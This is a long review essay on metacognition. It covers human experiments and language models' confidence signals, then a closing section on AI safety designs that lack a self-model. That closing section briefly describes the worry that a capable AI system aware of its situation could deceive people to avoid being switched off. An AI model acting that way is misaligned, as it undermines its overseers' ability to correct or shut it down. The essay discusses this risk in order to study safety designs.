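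## Does performance survive without self-monitoring on longer tasks?

Most experiments that found normal accuracy alongside poor self-monitoring share this limitation with the models. Subjects made one short choice between options the experimenter gave them, and their confidence mattered only afterwards, when they rated it, placed a bet or waited for a reward.

Most work leaves some decisions to the person doing it. Someone filling in a tax return has to decide when they have read the instructions carefully enough, which figures to check and whether to ask for help. These decisions depend partly on how likely the person thinks they are to be wrong. Someone who misjudges this could get each entry right on the first attempt as often as anyone else and still send off a worse return.

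### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps, a person gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the person notices and fixes half of their errors, accuracy per step rises to 95% and the chance of success rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Losing the monitoring would cut the success rate from 60% to 35%, but a test that scored only the first attempt at each step would show 90% accuracy with or without monitoring.

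This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that the person never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, and that repairs always work. If errors cluster, for example because the person is tired, more attempts will contain no errors, so the success rate without monitoring will be above 35% and monitoring will usually add less.

The other two assumptions are easy to relax. Observers A and B both got 80% of their answers right and had low confidence in 40% of them. Suppose each now redoes every low-confidence answer once, with a fresh look and the same 80% chance of being right. Out of 100 answers, A keeps 60, of which 54 are right, and gets 32 of the 40 repeats right, for a total of 86. B also keeps 60, but only 48 are right, so 32 correct repeats bring its total to 80, the same as before. The middle row of the table shows the observer with noisy read-out whose M-ratio was close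 to that of Fleming's prefrontal patients.

| Observer | M-ratio | Right first time | Right after repeats | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 80% | 86% | 22% |
| Noisy read-out | 0.52 | 80% | 83% | 16% |
| B | 0 | 80% | 80% | 11% |

A succeeds twice as often as B with the same first-order performance, but this benefit depends on the repeats being more accurate than the answers they replace. A was right on 65% of the low-confidence answers, so if those items were hard and the repeats were also right 65% of the time, A would gain nothing either.

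### Deciding when to stop

The arithmetic matters only if people use their confidence to decide what to do next. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, tested whether confidence helps people decide when they have seen enough. Twenty people watched a stream of striped patches, four a second, and judged which of two overlapping sets of orientations the patches came from. Each patch was weak evidence, so waiting longer made a correct answer more likely. In separate blocks, participants were told to answer when they had a 70%, 85% or 90% chance of being right. They typically waited for about 6.5, 11.5 and 15 patches, and were right 72%, 80% and 82% of the time. They waited longer when the target was higher, but not long enough to reach 85% or 90%.

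On another day, the same people rated their confidence in each answer. Those who had adjusted their stopping points more appropriately also had higher M-ratios (p = 0.004, or 0.026 without two outliers). How well they adjusted had no detectable relation to their d', so differences in task ability don't seem to explain the link. But this is a correlation in 20 people, and the instructions practically told them to consult their confidence. Balsdon and colleagues leave testing causation to future research.

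They also replayed the same sequences with the number of patches fixed. Showing two fewer patches than a person had ever chosen to see lowered d' from 1.50 to 1.01, but showing four more than they had ever chosen had no detectable benefit. People had apparently stopped using new patches for the choice once they had decided, but their confidence ratings showed no clear sign of the same cut-off. In a follow-up, *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, the last few patches again added little to predictions of people's choices when the sequence was longer than they needed. So people may decide when to stop using new evidence even if the experimenter controls the display. The shapes and faces in the stimulation experiments appeared too briefly for this to matter much.

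### Looking again

A person who is unsure can also ask for more information. Accuracy and confidence usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which one drives the request. *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated them by using weak displays and inconsistent displays that were matched for accuracy. With the inconsistent displays, the 20 participants were less confident and more often asked for more information before answering. A preregistered replication with 50 people found the same.

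People might look again at an inconsistent display for reasons other than their confidence, such as it looking messy. But a 2019 follow-up, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, found that confidence still predicted how often people chose to see the display again (p = 0.003) after the analysis accounted for the strength and variability of the evidence, accuracy and response time.

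A more recent experiment varied how hard it was to respond, without changing the picture. In *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions*, Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge whether a striped patch was vertical or horizontal and click on a large or a small target to answer. Earlier work by Sanchez and colleagues had found that more demanding responses made people more confident but no more accurate, so if confidence guides requests for information, people should ask less often when the target is small. They asked to see the patch again on 46% of trials with small targets and 53% with large ones, although they needed the help no less with small targets. Their accuracy did not reliably differ overall, and at the one screen position where it did, it was lower with small targets (68% against 76%).

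This is fairly good evidence that people's requests for information can differ from their need for it, but Loretani and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so its role is inferred from the earlier work. The two percentages are also adjusted for movement time. Small targets slowed movements by about 0.3 seconds, and people made more requests when they moved more slowly, so the unadjusted difference may have been smaller.

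*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* used a task closer to real work, in which people diagnosed diseases in stages and could ask for more information. People given a little relevant knowledge asked 15 percentage points less often than people given none, and 22 points less often than people given more. A little knowledge may have made them overconfident. However, the experiment changed both what people knew and how sure they were, so it can't isolate the effect of confidence.

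### Two decisions that both have to be right

In a sequence of decisions, people often don't find out whether an early one was right until the end. Confidence can then substitute for the missing feedback, according to the review *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making*. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions*, Van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues (2016) studied sequences of only two decisions. People judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, then whether a second cloud was moving up or down. They scored points only if both answers were right, and got no feedback between the two.

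People were faster and less accurate on the second answer when they had got the first one wrong. A model of their choices and response times suggested that they required more evidence for the second answer when they were more confident in the first. This is a sensible use of time. If extra effort would raise accuracy on the second answer from 80% to 90%, it adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of getting both right when the first answer is 95% likely to be right, but only 5.5 points when the first is 55% likely to be right.

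A lapse of attention could also spoil both decisions, but it wouldn't explain why the first cloud's difficulty, which the computer chose at random, affected the second decision. The effect also didn't carry over from one pair of decisions to the next.

Van den Berg and colleagues analysed data from only three people, though each did thousands of trials. They didn't ask for confidence in the first answer, because asking might have disturbed the second. Instead, they estimated it from other trials with the same difficulty and outcome and a similar response time. For two of the three people, this estimate predicted the second decision better than the difficulty of the first did.

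Confidence doesn't always raise accuracy in this setting. Doubt about the first answer made the second answer worse but saved people time. An experimenter who scored only the second decision would see the harm from self-monitoring and miss the time saved.

### Changing one's mind

People can also use confidence to decide whether to revise an answer. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026) showed 34 people the same pair of circles twice and asked both times which was larger. People changed their answer on 12.0% of trials when their confidence in the first answer was high and 20.5% when it was low. Confidence still predicted these changes after controlling for the size difference and whether the first answer was right.

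*Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether confidence itself causes the difference. Some dots on a display moved in the correct direction and others in the opposite direction. Having more dots move in each direction raised people's confidence by about 2 percentage points but left their accuracy almost unchanged. After answering, they saw a second set of dots, which always moved in the correct direction, and could revise their answer.

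The people whose confidence rose most also showed the largest drop in changes of mind (r = −0.69 in 28 people), and two further studies found the same relationship. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between ordinary ratings and behaviour, but those people may also have responded differently to the display in other ways. Brain recordings from 25 people suggested how the effect might arise. After confident answers, neural activity tracked new evidence that agreed with the answer but hardly tracked evidence that didn't.

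Because the second set of dots was always helpful, ignoring it could only do harm. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* similarly found that people looked longer at the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and that the more they did this, the less often they changed their minds. These habits do little harm when confidence is informative, since most confident answers are right, but they make errors harder to correct when damage or a misleading display makes people confident in them.

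### Setting reminders

The longest tasks in this research involve remembering to do something later. In one, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few that must go to a different side, shown by a colour that fades after two seconds. People can memorise the side or set a reminder by moving the circle next to it straight away. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, conclude that such reminders are highly effective. In Ngai and Gilbert (2026), *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people without special training got 65% of the circles that had to go to a different side right from memory and 97% with reminders.

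Each correct circle earned 10 points from memory but fewer with a reminder, so the best strategy depended on how good a person's memory was:

$$\text{break-even value} = 10 \times \frac{\text{accuracy from memory}}{\text{accuracy with reminders}}$$

For these people, reminders were on average worth using only if using them earned more than about 6.7 points, but people were willing to use them for about 5.1. They also underestimated their memory, which would explain at least part of their overuse of reminders.

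There is some causal evidence that confidence affects how much people rely on external help. Ngai and Gilbert describe a 2020 experiment in which encouraging feedback or easier practice made people more confident and led them to set fewer reminders, without changing how well they remembered. But in a study by Grinschgl and colleagues, false feedback changed people's confidence in their memory and did not change how much they relied on external help in a copying task.

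Making confidence more accurate has had less consistent effects. In an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, training improved people's estimates of their memory but not their use of reminders. Ngai and Gilbert added a small payment for good scores and had people predict their score on five practice trials, telling them after each one how they had done. Among 164 people, the trained group overused reminders by 0.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the others. A second experiment with 416 people didn't replicate this on its preregistered measure. In an analysis that was not preregistered and counted overuse and underuse alike, the trained group did end up closer to the best strategy.

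All this concerns people's overall confidence in their memory, not their insight into individual answers. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, measured both in 138 people. Those with less confidence in their memory were more biased towards reminders, but insight into individual answers, measured by M-ratio on two visual tasks, didn't predict reminder use. This is unsurprising because people chose their strategy before each trial, when they had no individual answers to judge. According to *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, people who think of reminders themselves also rely on confidence, so the link doesn't depend on an experimenter offering the option.

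### Control without confidence

A sceptic could doubt that people need confidence to stop, check and revise sensibly. Slow answers are more often wrong, so a person who looked again after every slow answer would catch many errors without estimating the chance of being right. In Loretani's experiment, people who took longer to commit to an answer were less accurate and much more likely to ask for another look. Conflict could work in the same way, with the brain delaying two strongly competing responses until more evidence arrives. In Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda's scans, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier research had linked to conflict, was more active when people changed their answers. Confidence in the first answer was associated with activity in a different region, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex.

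People can probably make some corrections without a separate judgement of confidence. The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets to report the direction of moving dots. Occasionally they veered from one target to the other, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, so people must have been using evidence that they had already seen but not yet fully processed. This late evidence alone can explain the corrections.

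Response time can't be the whole explanation, since confidence still predicted requests to look again after the 2019 analysis accounted for response time. But confidence ratings depend partly on response time and other cues, so statistics can't fully separate confidence from those cues. Van den Berg's estimates of confidence also came entirely from difficulty, outcome and response time.

The objection is a weaker argument against the need for self-monitoring on longer tasks than it first appears. A rule such as "look again after a slow answer" helps only because slow answers are more likely to be wrong, so following it is a crude form of self-monitoring. Someone who lost every such cue would, like observer B, repeat good and bad answers alike. The objection does weaken the inference from inaccurate confidence ratings to poor control, since Fleming's prefrontal patients might rate their confidence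 inaccurately and still know when to look again.

Evidence is scarce. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that few studies have directly examined how distorted confidence affects the search for information. A direct test would let patients like Fleming's repeat any answer they doubted, then compare their final accuracy with that of healthy people who started at the same level. If the patients gained as much from the repeats, they must have been using cues that their ratings didn't reflect. If they gained less, they would have a loss of competence that their normal accuracy on single choices didn't reveal. The table suggests a difference of only about three percentage points per answer, so seven patients would be far too few to detect it.

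## Do language models show the same separation?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In some ways, models suit this question better than patients do, because researchers can ask a model 10,000 questions, then ask them again with part of its internal activity altered, and compare the answers. Research into whether models can tell which of their answers are right largely began with Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, and several groups have since applied measures and theories from human research.

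### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it answers a multiple-choice question with "2", the probability of "2" is a natural measure of its confidence. For an answer of L tokens, researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

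Here p is the probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it. Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is and use the number or phrase in its reply, which they call its stated or verbal confidence. Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

These readings can disagree because different things affect them. Token probability may be split between phrasings of the same answer, such as "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", even when the model strongly favors that answer. Stated confidence is generated text, so it depends on how the request is worded. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the token probabilities. A probe is trained with an answer key that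 the model isn't given, so it may pick up information that doesn't affect the model's output.

In tests described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models' stated confidence was near chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while probes reached an AUROC2 of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items. The paper calls this a failure of read-out, which is also how the single-value model with a noisy read-out explains a low M-ratio in people.

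Only stated confidence, or a decision such as declining to answer, is clearly the model's own judgement of its performance. A token probability is closer to the single value x, which fixes the choice and also carries information about accuracy. It counts as self-monitoring only if the model's later behaviour depends on it. A probe, like an electrode in a monkey's brain, shows that the information exists but not that anything uses it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes could decode confidence in Gemma 3 27B even from places where altering the activity had no effect on the model's confidence ratings.

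### Three models, three two-choice tasks

The closest copy of a human experiment comes from Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. They gave three models tasks with only two possible answers, as d' and meta-d' require. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. Each model did 20,000 trials of the positive-or-negative task and 10,000 of each of the other two, compared with 200 per task for Fleming's patients.

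| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative: d' | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Positive or negative: M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Positive or negative: AUROC2 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing: d' | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| Speech or writing: M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Speech or writing: AUROC2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the": d' | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
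| Missing "the": M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Missing "the": AUROC2 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

On the first task, the three models performed equally well without a staircase procedure adjusting the difficulty to equalise them, but DeepSeek's confidence reflected noticeably less of the available evidence. So self-monitoring can vary independently of performance in language models too.

The second task gives a little more evidence of separation. DeepSeek had a higher d' than GPT-5 (2.52 against 2.31) but a lower meta-d' (1.65 against 2.00). This kind of cross-over rules out a single process behind both scores. It is weaker evidence than the same pattern in two patients would be, because models from different companies differ in many ways. One known difference is that GPT-5 could reason before it replied, while DeepSeek ran with reasoning turned off, so GPT-5 may have had more to base its ratings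 on. As with people, two kinds of noise in one chain of processing could also produce the pattern.

AUROC2 rose and fell closely with d' across the nine combinations of model and task (a rank correlation of 0.9), as it does in people. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC2 when judging positive and negative sentences than Mistral had when judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

The highest of these M-ratios are close to the average of 0.88 among Fleming's healthy participants. But the sentences varied in difficulty, which can inflate M-ratio, so the figures don't show that the models have as much insight as people.

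### Questions without two possible answers

M-ratio doesn't work for open-ended questions, which are most of what people ask language models. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used it, but a later version left it out. M-ratio depends on d', which requires two kinds of stimulus, such as left-leaning and right-leaning patches, and a question like "Who wrote this novel?" has no such pair. Treating correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds makes the calculation possible, but then d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio stays near 1 however informative the confidence is.

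Cacioli replaced it with a measure from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Observer A scores only about 0.09 despite nearly ideal confidence, and observer B scores 0. A's score is low because the measure doesn't account for how much a perfect judge could have learned from the same evidence. The measure therefore corrects for accuracy less fully than M-ratio does.

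Cacioli tested four small models on 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from a second dataset. Each model answered every question at seven randomness settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer. The table shows the results at one setting.

| | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: information | Trivia: AUROC2 | Second dataset: information |
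|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.108 |

Earlier versions reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. This was largely a marking error. The automatic marker often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, and missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After a partial fix, the rank correlation between accuracy and how informative confidence was came to −0.80 on the trivia questions and zero on the second dataset. With only four models, a correlation at least as strong as −0.80 in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

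Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, made all four models less accurate but hardly changed how informative confidence was in three of them. This resembles the missing half of the double dissociation, worse performance with intact monitoring. But it could occur without a separate monitor, because when randomness leads a model to choose an unlikely word, that word also lowers the average probability of the answer, which can automatically lower the confidence score.

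### What the rating scale does

People's M-ratio can fall just because they use a rating scale inconsistently, and language models have trouble with scales too. In *Beyond 0–100* (first titled *Rescaling Confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence after each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Three numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions but got only 79% of those right.

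On a scale from 0 to 20, every model's meta-d' rose by 0.03 to 0.12, while accuracy stayed about the same. Narrowing the scale to 60–100 made the ratings worse, lowering GPT-5.2's meta-d' from 1.84 to 1.38, because the models still clustered their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. Dai and Wang also report M-ratios, but they calculate d' from the confidence ratings, the step Cacioli rejects. Their meta-d' is safer to use because it still measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

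A model's monitoring score can change even when the model and its accuracy stay the same. If two patients showed the same difference, a researcher might well look for a brain lesion to explain it.

### Do more accurate models monitor themselves better?

A small medical study suggests that newer models don't always have more informative confidence. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 imaginary cases in which the model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression, and presented each case in three prompt formats. On the 108 trials that had a correct answer, GPT-4.1-nano was 93.5% accurate, with a mean confidence of 78.4% and an AUROC2 of 0.876.

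On average, the model was underconfident. But five of its seven errors came from Alzheimer's cases with moderate evidence and some conflicting signs of depression. On those cases it was right 44% of the time, with a mean confidence of 73%. Its confidence fell when information was missing but did not reliably fall when the evidence conflicted.

| | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
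| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

The comparison between models gives slightly different figures for GPT-4.1-nano. Most of the ranking depends on a few errors, three of which can come from the same case. Only GPT-5-nano made enough errors for a reasonably stable score, but it was also much less accurate, which by itself lowers AUROC2. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so the comparison can't measure whether its confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

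Nazzal's exploratory M-ratio of 0.31 for GPT-4.1-nano is hard to believe. On Servajean and Servajean's first task, GPT-5 had almost the same AUROC2 and a similar d', but its M-ratio was 0.86. The low figure is probably due more to fitting a curve to seven errors than to the model.

In the better studies, greater skill doesn't seem to bring better self-monitoring automatically. Among Servajean and Servajean's models, the most accurate one had the lowest M-ratio on one task and the highest on another, though the differences on the second task were too uncertain to matter in practice. Accuracy also didn't reliably predict how informative confidence was in Cacioli's four models. Nobody has yet measured enough models on suitable tasks to rule out a moderate link.

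Training could affect metacognition and task performance differently. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that people or automatic checks approve of, might encourage confident wording whether or not an answer is right. Cacioli's two Llama models offer limited evidence on later training in general. The instruct version, which had extra training to follow instructions, was 10.6 percentage points more accurate on trivia than the base version. Its confidence was somewhat less informative on trivia and slightly more informative on the second dataset, so sensitivity did not consistently fall. This comparison doesn't measure calibration and can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

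### Editing a confidence signal

One dissociation is built into the arithmetic of these models. A model gives each option i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives four options scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Raising the temperature τ from 1 to 4.1 lowers the first option's probability from 83% to 40%, but that option is still the most probable. A model that always picks the most probable option will therefore give the same answers at any τ, even though its confidence changes. Researchers adjust τ after training to correct overconfidence. This changes how high the model's confidence is, and so resembles the many human experiments that shifted metacognitive bias without changing accuracy.

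*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* also found no change in accuracy when its prompts stopped asking for a confidence rating. But this removes only the report, and any signal behind it may remain.

Dharshan Kumaran's group at Google DeepMind has come closer to a lesion. In the study of verbal confidence, Gemma 3 27B first answered trivia questions. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and asked for a confidence category. They suspected that the model stored a confidence signal at the line break just after the answer, before the text had asked for any rating, and they tested this in several ways:

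- Adding a pattern of activity typical of high or low confidence at the line break raised or lowered the rating.
- Replacing the activity there with an average over many trials partly disrupted the ratings.
- Transplanting the activity from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

The same interventions had little or no effect one token later, or at the token just before the answer, where the model had chosen its first word. This is good evidence for a stage that contributes to confidence and not to the answer. But the answer was already in the prompt when the researchers intervened, so the interventions could not have made it worse. Experiments that apply a magnetic pulse after a person has responded have the same limitation.

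Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored signal is a second evaluation of the answer, as in Fleming and Daw's second-order model. The signal explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. However, some of the extra variation may be error, because stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC2 of 0.71 versus 0.75). The signal could also be a later reading of evidence the model had already used, which is the rival explanation for error detection in people.

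Averaging out the activity at the line break had no clear effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, apparently because other parts of its written reasoning carried the same information. Lesions can fail to produce a deficit for a similar reason.

In a second experiment, the intervention came before the answer, when it could have made the answer worse. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 500 difficult factual questions with four options and a fifth for declining to answer. They found the difference in the model's activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it just before the model answered. Without intervention, the model declined 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence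 lowered it to 7.0%.

Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% when the intervention pushed it toward low confidence to 53.7% when it was pushed toward high confidence. Of all the questions, the share answered correctly rose from about 20% to 50%, and the share answered wrongly rose from about 14% to 43%. If the intervention changed only which questions the model declined, the model got about 51% of the extra questions right. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention didn't destroy its ability to answer. But these figures can't show whether its answers to particular questions changed, because it answered a different set of questions in each condition.

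Like most brain stimulation, the intervention mainly altered bias. It raised or lowered confidence overall and didn't specifically impair the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also defined high confidence partly by how little probability the model gave to declining to answer, so the intervention may have acted on the option to decline as well as on confidence in the answer.

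The same paper has more direct evidence that models use something like self-monitoring. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the analysis accounted for token probabilities, which were the better guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. The rate of declining ranged from 27% to 82% across models, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning or something else in training caused this variation.

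The group's other papers provide evidence for both a single signal and a second evaluation. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2026) apply the framework that Lak's team used for rats and find that, under some conditions, answer probabilities behave as if they were read from one decision variable. When models were allowed to decline to answer, they withheld doubtful answers almost optimally, which raised accuracy on the questions they did answer to nearly 100%.

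In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had models check their answers and then try to correct them. Activity at the line break predicted which errors a model would detect, even after accounting for its stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the signal at the line break recovered error detection. Losing this signal should therefore lower final accuracy on a task that allows corrections, much as it would for a person who can redo doubtful answers.

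None of these experiments is fully equivalent to a lesion. An equivalent experiment would remove the confidence signal before the model answers, make it answer every question, and check that accuracy did not fall while AUROC2 fell to the chance level of 0.5. A second round, in which the model could revise its answers, would then show how much losing the signal hurts performance.

### Can another model do the monitoring as well?

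A person seems to have information about their own doubts that an onlooker lacks. If a language model has similar information about itself, it should predict its own correctness better than another model can.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would get exam-style questions right, without seeing its answers. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama gets about 78% of such questions right, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same. This comparison could therefore easily miss a difference in insight. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen did better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

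Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that tests can also miss private information because models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models they tested agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on one model could predict another's errors by detecting that its own model would struggle. On full sets of questions, probes on a model's own activity did little or no better than probes on another model's.

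When the team looked only at cases where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own activity gained an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics they still had none. This makes sense if the private information is about whether a model can retrieve a particular fact, which depends on what it happened to learn. The difficulty of a calculation is easier to judge from outside. The advantage is small, though, and a probe shows only that the information is available, so the model itself may not use it.

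Studies are just as divided on whether models can predict their own behaviour, which depends more on self-models than on self-monitoring. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how they would respond to altered prompts, but a different model given the same training predicted their responses equally well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models were no better than chance at judging the temperature used to generate their own text. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanations did, even when the different model was stronger. Some researchers attribute such advantages to similarity, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A model resembles itself more than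 it resembles any other, so it could predict itself well without observing its own processing.

For correctness, then, these methods seem to detect mostly public information about which questions are hard. This is compatible with separate monitoring, but a model could also achieve a high AUROC2 without any introspection.

### Where the comparison with brains fails

Language models have no exact counterpart to the noise in the human models. A person who sees the same faint patch twice may give two different answers, and the bell curves of signal detection theory can describe that variation. A language model that always picks the most probable token will normally give the same answer each time it sees a question, so the curves describe differences between questions instead. Its d' and meta-d' are still useful summaries, but a low M-ratio can't have quite the same meaning as it does for a person,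 whose evidence may become noisier before they rate their confidence.

Models also learned to express confidence from human writing, so a rating of 95 may reflect how often people write "95" or how experts usually sound on a topic. This explanation doesn't apply to rats, whose confidence is measured by how long they wait for water.

The biggest difference is that Lak's team could silence a piece of tissue that contributed to waiting but not to odour judgements, whereas a language model applies the same parameters at every token. The parameters that form a confidence signal at the line break are also at work while the model composes its answer, and erasing the signal at that point leaves them intact. A model could therefore have a distinct confidence signal without a distinct component that an engineer could remove.

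## Can a capable AI system work with self-monitoring removed or kept outside?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building very capable systems that know nothing about themselves. They worry that a system with goals and a good understanding of its own situation could work out that people might switch it off, and could deceive them to prevent this. A system with no representation of itself would have trouble making such a plan.

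### Two designs without a self-model

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes suggested a program that would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge dataset, such as the whole internet. This would give it a model of the world with no concept of "me". If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project was using that computer, but would have no reason to conclude that it was that project.

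An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People looking for a cure for cancer would ask this one for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years, and then try the treatment from that scenario themselves. Byrnes thought that a system with no knowledge of its own physical existence could not manipulate people or try to preserve itself.

Later questions are harder. Once newspapers had reported the earlier cure, the most likely way to find a cure for Alzheimer's might be for the scientists in Mexico to ask their oracle again, so the program would have to predict its own output. Byrnes proposed asking only about scenarios in which nobody has access to an AI oracle.

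One reader objected that a system often predicts the world better if it represents itself as something that affects it. The reader thought that two of Byrnes's three example systems might therefore develop self-models, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. Byrnes conceded that the third example was wrong too. Sixteen days after the first proposal, Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. Byrnes now hoped that restricting the questions and fixing the training data in advance would be enough. Byrnes also suspected that cutting off information about a system's own reasoning would make it worse at modelling the world, since it helps to know how one came to believe something. A later note says Byrnes is no longer excited about this direction either.

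Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more developed design, the "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would act only by stating probabilities. It would also have no built-in awareness of its situation and would carry nothing over from one question to the next.

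One part of the system would propose theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, T)$$

If two theories fit the data equally well, and an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under one and a 41% chance under the other, the system should report the average, 21%. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training often lets a network settle on a single theory, and it might then report 1% with great confidence.

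Scientist AI's designers also want to train it to learn how much to trust its own outputs. It would therefore have self-monitoring, which they regard as a safety feature, even though it would lack a self-model. Byrnes's oracle would also keep confidence estimates, attaching probabilities to its scenarios so that people could discard the wildly improbable ones.

### The case for more metacognition

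In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems need more metacognition. They use the word broadly, to include recognising one's own ignorance, looking for other perspectives and choosing between strategies. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, which takes more than knowledge of cardiology.

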